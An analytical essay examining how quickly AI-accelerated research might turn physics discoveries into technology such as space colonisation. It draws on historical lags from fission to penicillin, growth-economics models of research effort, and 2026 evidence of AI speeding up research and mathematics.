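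Carroll replies, fairly convincingly, that Newton's law of gravity doesn't indicate where it will fail, whereas an effective field theory specifies the energies at which it should work. The argument assumes that the world obeys quantum mechanics and relativity, and that distant events don't influence each other directly. Carroll admits that any of these assumptions could be slightly wrong. For instance, a force that depended on how particles were arranged could have escaped the usual tests.

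Rutherford's generation also had more clues from ordinary matter. By 1903 physicists knew that radium stays warmer than its surroundings, and they could not explain what powered the Sun. They had evidence of a huge store of energy but no way to release it. Dark matter and the other gaps in the Standard Model don't point to a comparable store within reach. At the usual estimates of dark matter's density and speed, a one-square-kilometre collector that turned all the dark matter streaming through it into energy would yield about 14 megawatts. That is roughly a hundredth of the sunlight that falls on the same area near Earth.

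The more serious gap in Carroll's argument is that engineers don't have to stay within everyday conditions. They could build a machine to make exotic particles and then use them. Carroll answers that undiscovered particles either take enormous accelerators to make and decay almost at once, or hardly interact with matter. This answer is weaker than the rest of the argument because it is a guess about what remains to be found.

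Physicists have looked for exceptions, but the conditions are demanding. Karliner and Rosner (2017), in *Quark-level analogue of nuclear fusion with doubly-heavy baryons*, found that fusing two particles that each contain a bottom quark would release about 138 million eV, nearly eight times as much as fusing deuterium and tritium. But such particles last only about a trillionth of a second, and an accelerator would have to supply the 11 billion eV equivalent to their combined mass. A fuel that people must first make can store energy but can't be a net source of it. This fuel also couldn't store energy better than antimatter, which physicists can already make in tiny amounts and which turns entirely into energy, along with an equal mass of matter.

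A catalyst is more promising, because one particle could trigger many reactions. Muons already do this. A muon can take the place of an electron and draw hydrogen nuclei close enough to fuse, but it catalyses only about 100 fusions, too few to recover the energy used to make it. *Stau-catalyzed Nuclear Fusion* proposes using the stau, a heavy particle that supersymmetry predicts, if it lives long enough. Making a stau would also take a lot of energy. According to *Stau-catalyzed d-t Nuclear Fusion* (2012), operators would have to free each stau from the helium it sticks to and reuse it at least $10^{13}$ times to break even on energy, so it would have to survive for about 300 days.

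The magnetic monopole, a particle with a single magnetic pole, would be far more powerful. Many theories that unite the three non-gravitational forces predict monopoles that make protons decay. This would release almost all of a proton's mass as energy, over 250 times as much per particle of fuel as fusing deuterium and tritium. The monopole would survive and could repeat the process. *Proton stability in grand unified theories, in strings, and in branes* explains that this process is not suppressed, as the effects of very heavy particles usually are, so a monopole could trigger it in ordinary matter at ordinary energies. In *Theory Vision, LHCP 2016*, Wilczek imagines monopoles powering civilisation for hundreds of billions of years after the stars run down.

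But nobody has found a monopole, and the catalysis is still a hypothesis. Wilczek expects a mass of around $10^{15}$ TeV, about 70 trillion times the LHC's design energy, so no foreseeable accelerator could make one. Natural monopoles must be very rare, since a search under an Italian mountain implies that at most about four slow ones a year cross an area the size of a football pitch.

New propulsion faces similar limits. A drive that pushed against nothing would violate the conservation of momentum, one of the best-tested laws in physics. Pushing against an undiscovered field would work only if the field interacted strongly with ordinary matter, and searches for new forces have made that unlikely.

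For the causal reading to hold, physicists would have to find something that lasts, acts strongly on ordinary matter and is available in bulk, and engineers would have to put it to use within a year. A cheap, long-lived catalyst could qualify, but there is no evidence that one exists. The pace reading doesn't depend on such a discovery, because settlers can manage with known physics. Colonisation might even begin before anyone solves high-energy physics.

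## How long discoveries have taken to become working technology

If physicists did find a long-lived catalyst, or something else that settlers could use, the most encouraging precedent for turning it into technology would be nuclear fission. Engineers made a weapon from fission in about six and a half years, which was unusually fast.

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. By spring, physicists in Paris and New York had shown that fission frees enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945.

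Making the explosive was the slow part. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that works in a bomb. Separating it, or making plutonium instead, took enormous plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Those two sites accounted for more than 80% of the project's spending, compared with about 4% for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

Nuclear electricity took much longer. Soviet engineers connected a small reactor to the grid in 1954, and Britain opened Calder Hall, the first power station of industrial size, in 1956, almost 18 years after the discovery. Governments wanted bombs first, and engineers had to find materials that could survive years of heat and radiation.

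### Where the time went in other cases

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, derived the rocket equation and argued that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space where gunpowder could not. The research group Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), counts 41 years from then to the first rocket in space, a German V-2 in 1944. For most of that time hardly anyone paid for rocket development, but the German army got a rocket into space 12 years after it started funding liquid-fuelled designs in 1932. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

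In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and television around the world with three satellites that would stay above fixed points on the equator. Epoch AI puts his proposal about 19 years early. The idea was sound, but no rocket could yet reach the necessary orbit. Clarke also imagined crewed stations, but transistors and silicon solar cells later made uncrewed satellites practical. The first satellite of this type reached its position in 1964, only seven years after Sputnik, and a commercial service followed in 1965.

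Penicillin took about 16 years to go from discovery to large-scale use, and it was neglected for most of that time. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but could not purify the substance responsible. About ten years later Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, came across Fleming's paper while reading old literature. Chain, Howard Florey and their colleagues cured infected mice in 1940 and treated their first patient in 1941. The patient improved, then died when the penicillin ran out. American companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks, and by the summer of 1944 they could supply the Allied armies in Normandy.

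The transistor took less time to develop because its inventors worked for a company that wanted one. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, demonstrated it in December 1947, and transistor radios went on sale in 1954. Manufacturers spent much of those seven years learning to make extremely pure crystals and reliable devices. The lag more than triples if it is counted from 1931, when physicists worked out the quantum theory of semiconductors.

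High-temperature superconductors have been slow to become working technology, even though the early research moved quickly. These materials carry current without resistance at temperatures that are very cold but much easier to reach than those older superconductors need. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered the first in 1986, and within about a year other physicists had one that worked in liquid nitrogen, which is cheap. But the materials are brittle ceramics, and they carry large currents only if their crystals line up almost perfectly along the whole wire. Manufacturers needed about two decades to produce good superconducting tape in long lengths, and power companies still use it in only a few short cables.

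Physicists in Cambridge fused hydrogen nuclei in 1934, four years before anyone split uranium. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but nobody has yet built a fusion power station. Designers have to hold fuel at over 100 million degrees, and they learn how it behaves by building a series of large machines. The countries behind ITER, an experimental reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and don't expect to begin experiments until 2034.

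| Technology | Starting point | First large-scale use | Lag (years) | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1938 | 1945 | 7 | Producing the explosive |
| Fission power | 1938 | 1956 | 18 | Military priorities, reactor engineering |
| Rockets | 1903 | 1944 | 41 | Lack of funding, then testing |
| Communication satellites | 1945 | 1965 | 20 | Waiting for rockets |
| Penicillin | 1928 | 1944 | 16 | Neglect, then mass production |
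| Transistor | 1947 | 1954 | 7 | Pure materials, manufacturing |
| High-temperature superconductors | 1986 | None yet | 40 so far | Making long, flexible wire |
| Fusion power | 1934 | None yet | 92 so far | Building and testing large machines |

AI could have made some of these lags much shorter. A system that read every new paper might have picked out Fleming's paper on penicillin in 1929, and the drug could then have arrived a decade earlier without any faster laboratory work. Somebody would still have had to pay for the work, though, and lack of money held up rocketry. Better theory might also have helped with superconductors, since physicists still don't agree on why the high-temperature ones work. It is harder to see how thought alone could have produced tonnes of enriched uranium.

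Most of these cases are famous because they succeeded. Epoch AI says it chose the examples of Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to illustrate a point, and that the record might look much worse if the failures were visible. Medical researchers have counted the failures among 101 very promising claims that appeared in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983. By 2003, only five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors were using only one of those widely, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. An average lag covers only the discoveries that became useful, so using it to predict how long a new discovery will take ignores the chance that the discovery never becomes useful.

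### What larger studies have measured

To avoid relying on famous cases, the economist Edwin Mansfield started from ordinary products. For *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), he took a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven industries, from drugs to oil, and asked their research executives about everything they had brought to market between 1975 and 1985. About 11% of the new products would have been developed much later, if at all, without academic research from the previous 15 years. For these products, and for new processes that also depended on recent academic research, the average time from the academic finding to the first sale or use was about seven years.

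That number is lower than it would be under a broader definition. Mansfield measured the lag from the most recent finding the firm needed, and left out research more than 15 years old. A fusion reactor that went on sale tomorrow might have a short lag by this method, because its designers would also have relied on recent work. The 15-year limit may matter less than it seems, since an earlier study by Gellman found an average lag of 7.2 years without it.

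Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, studied how long science takes to affect a whole industry's productivity by comparing measures of accumulated academic research with the output of manufacturing industries. The lag was roughly 20 years for science that an industry absorbed directly, about 10 for academic technology, which is closer to practical use, and about 30 for science that reached an industry through other industries. Adams concluded that firms spend far longer searching for useful knowledge and letting ideas mature than on development. If so, there is a lot for AI to speed up, because much of that searching is reading and thinking.

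Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the distance between science and technology in citations instead of years. In 2017 they linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research papers and counted the steps between them. A paper cited by a patent is one step away, and a paper cited by that paper is two. About 80% of papers with at least one citation could be traced to a patent, typically in two to four steps. This is good evidence that basic research often feeds into inventions, but that other researchers usually have to build on it first. However, an invention doesn't necessarily depend on the papers its patent cites, and a patent may never become a product.

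In 2008, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues took 32 medical treatments that at least one very highly cited study had found effective, and looked up when each was first described or patented. The median gap between that date and the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 14 to 44 years, as Science-Based Medicine reports. Counting from the first drug of the same general type raised the median to 27 years.

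The 24-year figure probably overstates how long good treatments take. The median was about 17 years for claims that later research did not contradict, and 44 years for claims that it wholly or partly refuted. Several of the refuted claims concerned old substances such as vitamin E, which people had been taking for decades before a study credited it with large benefits. For those substances, the figure measures how long it took someone to publish a mistaken claim.

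Seventeen years is also the usual figure for medicine as a whole, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 studies of delays in medical research and found that few were comparable. Some researchers had measured the time from a discovery to a drug, others from a clinical trial to an official guideline. One well-known estimate of 17 years was the sum of results from separate studies of different stages. Morris and colleagues calculated that properly accounting for the range in just one of those stages would change the estimate to 17 to 23 years.

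Other economists start counting once a product exists. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) examined how long 46 major new products were on the market before competitors began to enter. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that, across 166 countries, 15 technologies were adopted an average of 45 years after their invention.

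In a 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn explained that they inferred when each country adopted a technology from the shape of its usage curve, since use tends to rise steeply soon after adoption and then level off. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. About a third of their estimates were too imprecise or implausible to use.

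| What researchers followed | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products and processes | Last academic finding needed | First commercial use | 7 years |
| Manufacturing productivity | Academic research appears | Industry becomes more productive | 20 years |
| Medical treatments | First description or patent | First very highly cited study of benefit | 24 years |
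| Competing products | First commercial sale | Competitors enter | 33 years around 1900, 3.4 years in 1967–86 |
| Technologies across countries | Invention | Average country adopts | 45 years |

Mansfield's interval has the endpoint closest to the one in Altman's sentence, because colonisation could begin with a single project. But the interval starts too late for a claim about fundamental physics. Adams's 20 years and the medical figures start from earlier research, so they are better guides to the causal reading, even though neither is about spacecraft.

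### Whether lags have become shorter

Technologies seem to spread faster than they used to. Comin and Hobijn found that the average delay between a technology's invention and its adoption by a country shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in their sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend ran through the two centuries they studied, so it began long before computers. Agarwal and Gort found that competitors also became much quicker to copy new products.

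In a recent update, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found that the average lag had continued to fall, from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The average was 6 years for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

Part of this fall comes from how the invention dates were chosen. Fink and colleagues date 4G to 2009, when a company in Norway began selling the service. They date solar power to 1954, when Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell, and find a lag of 56 years. That lag would be decades shorter if they had counted from the first commercial solar farms. Dating 4G from the research behind it would add years to its lag. The data also end in 2023, so the averages for recent technologies can't include long lags, such as that of a country that adopts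 4G in 2030.

There is less evidence that the earlier stages have sped up. Mansfield repeated the survey with 77 firms for the years 1986 to 1994 and found a significantly shorter lag between academic research and products, according to AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*. But fusion and high-temperature superconductors have yet to become established technologies, even with the benefit of modern computers. Phone networks spread quickly because companies could add equipment to existing masts and customers were already buying new phones every few years, advantages that power stations and spacecraft lack.

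### How crash programmes saved time

Governments have sometimes cut lags sharply by treating a project as an emergency. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020) lists four ways to do this in medicine: spend more, work in parallel, take bigger risks and improve procedures. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used the first three on an enormous scale.

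Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making bomb material would work, so the Manhattan Project's leaders paid for several at once. They built plants at Oak Ridge that separated uranium-235 with magnets, with porous barriers and with heat, and reactors at Hanford that made plutonium. Los Alamos also worked on two bomb designs, one that fired two pieces of material together and one that used explosives to squeeze a ball of it.

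Los Alamos had a working plutonium bomb sooner because it had studied two designs in parallel. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium from reactors released so many stray neutrons that a bomb using the gun design would blow itself apart before much of the material had split. Los Alamos switched most of its effort to implosion, the squeezing method it had already begun to study, and tested it successfully a year later.

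Engineers also built before the science was settled. They began the barrier plant before anyone had made a satisfactory barrier, and designed the Hanford reactors when chemists had only tiny samples of plutonium to study. The first large reactor at Hanford shut itself down within hours of reaching high power in September 1944, because fission produced a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons. Luckily, the engineers had included about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and loading them overcame the problem.

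Apollo, the programme that put astronauts on the Moon, relied on similar gambles. NASA hired a company to build the lunar lander in 1962, more than three years before any spacecraft had made a soft landing and shown that the surface could support it. Managers also decided to fly all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on its first launch, in 1967, instead of testing them in flight one at a time. The third Saturn V carried a crew around the Moon. But haste also contributed to a fire during a ground test in January 1967 that killed three astronauts, and NASA didn't fly another crew for 21 months.

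At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each used about 0.4% of America's economic output in a year. Apollo employed around 400,000 people and needed no new physics, but it still took eight years from President Kennedy's speech in May 1961 to the Moon landing. The Manhattan Project took about three years after the army took over in 1942. Money and parallel work did not shorten these projects further because some steps had to happen in order. The uranium plants had to run for months before there was enough material for a bomb, and each rocket test had to wait for a finished rocket.

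The COVID-19 vaccines seem at first to be a better precedent for extreme compression. Vaccines often take more than ten years to develop, but Britain authorised the first of them to complete large trials less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. That would be a compression factor of about 11. In June 2020, Hanney and colleagues described how teams continued animal studies while starting human trials and planned each trial before the previous one had ended. Funders also discussed paying for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

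But the COVID-19 vaccine teams had started well before 2020. Hanney and colleagues note that researchers at Oxford and at the American company Inovio were already working on a vaccine for MERS, a related virus, and could adapt what they had. The lag from sequencing the virus to having a vaccine was short, but the lag from the research that made these vaccines possible was much longer. AI could prepare in a similar way, by designing machines for many possible discoveries before physicists know which will prove correct. Builders could then start sooner, though construction would still take time.

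### Running history ten times faster

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine all the discoveries and inventions from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925, to show how a century of progress in a decade might feel. In their scenario, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic test comes around 200 days after the discovery of fission. Dividing the exact interval by ten gives about 240 days.

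With a compression factor of 10, other intervals would still be longer than a year. Penicillin would take 19 months to go from Fleming's laboratory to Normandy, and rockets would take a little over four years to go from Tsiolkovsky's equation to space. Adams's typical 20-year lag would shrink to two years. Only technologies that would otherwise have taken ten years or less could arrive within a year. These include the atomic bomb and the transistor, but not communication satellites or nuclear power stations.

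Cutting a 20-year lag to one year would require a 20-fold acceleration, and even the atomic bomb's lag would have to shrink by a factor of almost seven. On the causal reading, Altman's forecast therefore requires either an acceleration close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's, applied to a lag as short as the shortest precedents, or a much greater acceleration.

The factor of 10 also has to apply to every stage, which MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect. They think progress will be fastest in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, and slower in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as high-energy particle physics. They also don't expect people to make decisions ten times faster. In their imagined 1928, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum.

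### Does adoption have to be slow?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think human decisions will set the pace. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will change the world much as electricity and the internet did. In slides with the same title, Narayanan writes that the transformation will come "over decades".

A better AI model is only the first of the four steps that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example. Training a better language model is invention, and building a legal research tool with it is innovation. Adoption means persuading law firms to use the tool. Diffusion may require firms to reorganise their work and governments to change the law. Faster AI research speeds up invention, but it doesn't make lawyers trust a new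 tool any sooner.

Electricity is a good example of how long a discovery can take to come into wide use. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners had arranged their buildings around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one big motor saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, which mostly had to wait for new buildings and a generation of managers who knew how to use them.

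In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that the arrival of AGI would be more like the arrival of skilled workers than the spread of a new machine. Cars were of little use without roads, petrol stations and mechanics, but a company can give a good engineer a desk and a problem on the first day, and the engineer works out how to fit in. AGI by definition could do the same. It could also do much of the work that made electrification slow, such as redesigning factories and training staff. Binder adds that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet.

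This reply is strong where the work is mostly thinking, such as designing a spacecraft, but weaker where somebody has to give permission. A hospital can't treat patients with an unapproved drug, however brilliant its new employees are, and an aviation regulator won't necessarily trust a safety analysis that an AI produced in an hour. Robots also can't spread like staff until companies have built and installed them.

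Still, much of the evidence for slow diffusion has little bearing on Altman's example. The 45-year average is about ordinary use in many countries, but a space colony doesn't need millions of people to adopt it. Apollo had only one customer, the US government. A rich company or a determined government with the money, machines and permission to launch could begin colonisation before most of the world's offices had decided whether to use AI.

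Binder also argues that slow diffusion would at worst delay rapid industrial growth, and that a few years' delay hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether such growth will happen. It is less useful here, because a few years' delay between solving the physics and colonising space would be several times the interval Altman described.

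## The argument that AI researchers could do a century of work in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's Moon landing in 1929 is only a thought experiment, but they think that a decade of progress at that speed is likely. It would begin soon after AI can do as much research as people do. The argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes roughly like this:

1. Technological progress depends mainly on research effort, the total cognitive work that people and AI put into research.
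2. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
3. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year.
4. AI research effort will probably equal human research effort within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.
5. It will keep growing very fast after that.
6. Total research effort will therefore grow by more than enough to produce a century of progress in ten years, even after allowing for diminishing returns.

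The 25-fold figure combines two trends. Each year, AI companies' computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. For example, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. If companies used all these gains to run more copies of models of the same ability, the number of copies would grow 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is an underestimate, because companies can also make the models smarter.

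With growth this fast, it hardly matters how little AI contributes at first. If AI did 1% as much research as people this year, it would do a quarter as much next year and about six times as much the year after.

But MacAskill and Moorhouse count AI research effort in equivalent human researchers, so their argument only works if AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. A model that wrote perfect code but chose bad problems would be very useful, yet running 25 times as many copies wouldn't produce 25 times as much research.

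### Why it takes 600 times the effort

Ten times the progress takes far more than ten times the effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much more with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, which economists measure by how much an economy can produce with a given amount of labour and equipment. The left-hand side is the growth rate of $A$. $S$ is research effort, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale.

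The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work. Researchers working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery or pursue the same dead end, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. MacAskill and Moorhouse set $\lambda$ at 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers make progress about 30 times as fast.

The exponent $\beta$ accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of progress stayed roughly the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse set $\beta$ to 2.4, the figure from Bloom and colleagues. With this value, each time the level of technology doubles, the same research effort makes it grow only about a fifth as fast.

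If research effort grows at a steady rate $g_S$, technology settles into a steady growth rate too:

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda g_S}{\beta} = \frac{0.75 \times 4\%}{2.4} = 1.25\%$$

A century of growth at 1.25% a year multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. For the same increase to happen in a decade, technology has to grow about ten times as fast, at 12.5% a year.

The notes to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* work out the effort this needs in two steps. Research effort must first jump by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5, to make progress ten times as fast straight away. Ideas then also get harder to find ten times as fast, so to keep up the pace, effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that multiplies it by another 29:

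$$10^{1/0.75} \times 1.4^{10} \approx 21.5 \times 28.9 \approx 620$$

Research effort won't jump 21-fold overnight, and if it grows smoothly, it has to end up higher to make up for slower progress in the early years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it would have to double about once a year, growing roughly 1,000-fold over the decade. Solving their equation directly gives about 2,700-fold, which is still small compared with the growth they expect.

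The value of $\lambda$ may be too pessimistic for AI. Some of the apparent duplication in the historical data may come from less able people entering research as it expands, whereas the millionth copy of a model is as capable as the first. But a million copies of one model might all produce the same ideas, which would make duplication worse.

### The conservative and aggressive cases

MacAskill and Moorhouse then estimate how much AI research effort could grow in the ten years after it catches up with human effort. In their conservative case, a power shortage has stopped training runs from growing, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. In the aggressive case, training runs keep growing and AI improves its own software, which makes it better at finding further improvements.

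| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | About $10^7$-fold | About $10^{14}$-fold |

Even the conservative case provides thousands of times more effort than the equation requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade. A later passage in their paper gives the conservative increase as ten billion, which contradicts their table, but the argument works with the smaller number.

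The aggressive case depends on a software feedback loop, to which they give roughly even odds. For the loop to sustain itself, doubling the research effort on AI software must at least double the software's performance. Otherwise, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. The loop must eventually end, but that may be a long way off because, by one estimate, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood.

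Growth could be much slower than in the conservative case and still exceed 1,000-fold. The equation is therefore a strong argument against the view that AI can replace human researchers but diminishing returns will cancel most of the benefit.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say less about the lag between a discovery and its use, though they mention in a note that several years might pass before more research effort leads to better technology. This lag would delay their fast decade but not prevent it, so it does little to weaken their argument. If Altman means that solving high-energy physics would make space colonisation possible, a fixed delay of several years would rule out his one-year gap.

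### When research in one field helps another

The equation treats technology as a single quantity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, instead divides the economy into sectors whose research can help one another. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help programmers write software.

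These links can make fields accelerate when they would slow down on their own, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each time a field's technology doubles, further advances become twice as hard, but the better technology lets the field do 1.6 times as much useful research. After each doubling, the field advances at $1.6 / 2 = 0.8$ times its previous speed, so it gradually slows down. Now suppose that a neighbouring field is in the same position, and that a doubling in either field multiplies useful research in the other by 1.4. If both double together, each then advances at $1.6 \times 1.4 / 2 = 1.12$ times its previous speed, so both accelerate.

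Davidson and colleagues add an economic link, in which better technology raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if the technological and economic links together are stronger than the diminishing returns. Automating research strengthens both links.

They also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. When AI did all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. No real economy can become infinite, so the result means growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

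*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar argument about organisations. If AI developers share their improvements, AI research as a whole can accelerate even when no single developer could achieve this alone. Once research is very fast, though, the time needed to develop each new model starts to limit the acceleration.

In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. Korinek also co-wrote the simulation with the six-year singularity. The two conclusions are compatible because the simulation includes both the economic link and some automation outside software.

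The links between particular fields matter most for the step from physics to space. Better software clearly helps people design spacecraft. It also helps particle physicists, but nobody has shown that it helps them enough to make up for a shortage of collider data.

### How much AI speeds up research now

Some of the best evidence comes from AI companies, which use their own models heavily. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, study its research from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 people at the company and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

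METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, an index combining scores from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

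METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have gone about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, and went 1.9 times as fast with it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July.

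A twofold speed-up is far below tenfold, and it comes from a company with some of the best AI in the world, working on a subject its staff know extremely well. But most of the speed-up appeared within about a year, so the trend may matter more than the current level.

One reason to expect more is that AI has become good at designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. In each test, the model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate coding agent did the programming. The model could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours in total. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

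Sherburn estimates that the best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Efficiency in using computing power for experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

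The three-month doubling time comes from a small sample of eight problems and depends on how progress is measured. When Sherburn used the models' final scores instead, the doubling time was 14.6 months and there was no sudden acceleration. The result is still directly relevant to the question of experiments, because a researcher who needs half as many can get twice as much done in the same laboratory. But it may not carry over to experiments with physical equipment.

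TasteVal gives the models a problem, but human researchers also have to choose their problems, and AI seems weaker at that. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The benchmark contains 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with those preferences about 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and random guessing would score 50%. A model with better judgement than the researchers could in principle score low because it disagreed with them, but that isn't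 the most likely explanation for a score of 60%.

Poor judgement in choosing problems matters less where people have already listed the ones they want solved. Particle physics has such a list, with dark matter and quantum gravity near the top. These problems are very broad, though, and much of a physicist's skill lies in finding a smaller question that somebody can answer.

### Progress without a laboratory

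AI's most impressive results in the autumn of 2026 were in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had found with Claude, was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, as they explained in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

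OpenAI had shown in October how much mathematics AI could do at once. It posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

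In the same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic problem in logic takes exponentially more time to solve as it gets bigger. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal model had found the central algorithm without human input.

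In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network, settling a question that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to AI and described their own part as checking, simplifying and explaining.

A tenfold speed-up no longer sounds far-fetched for problems like these. Mathematicians had failed to solve some of them for generations, and AI solved many others in a single batch.

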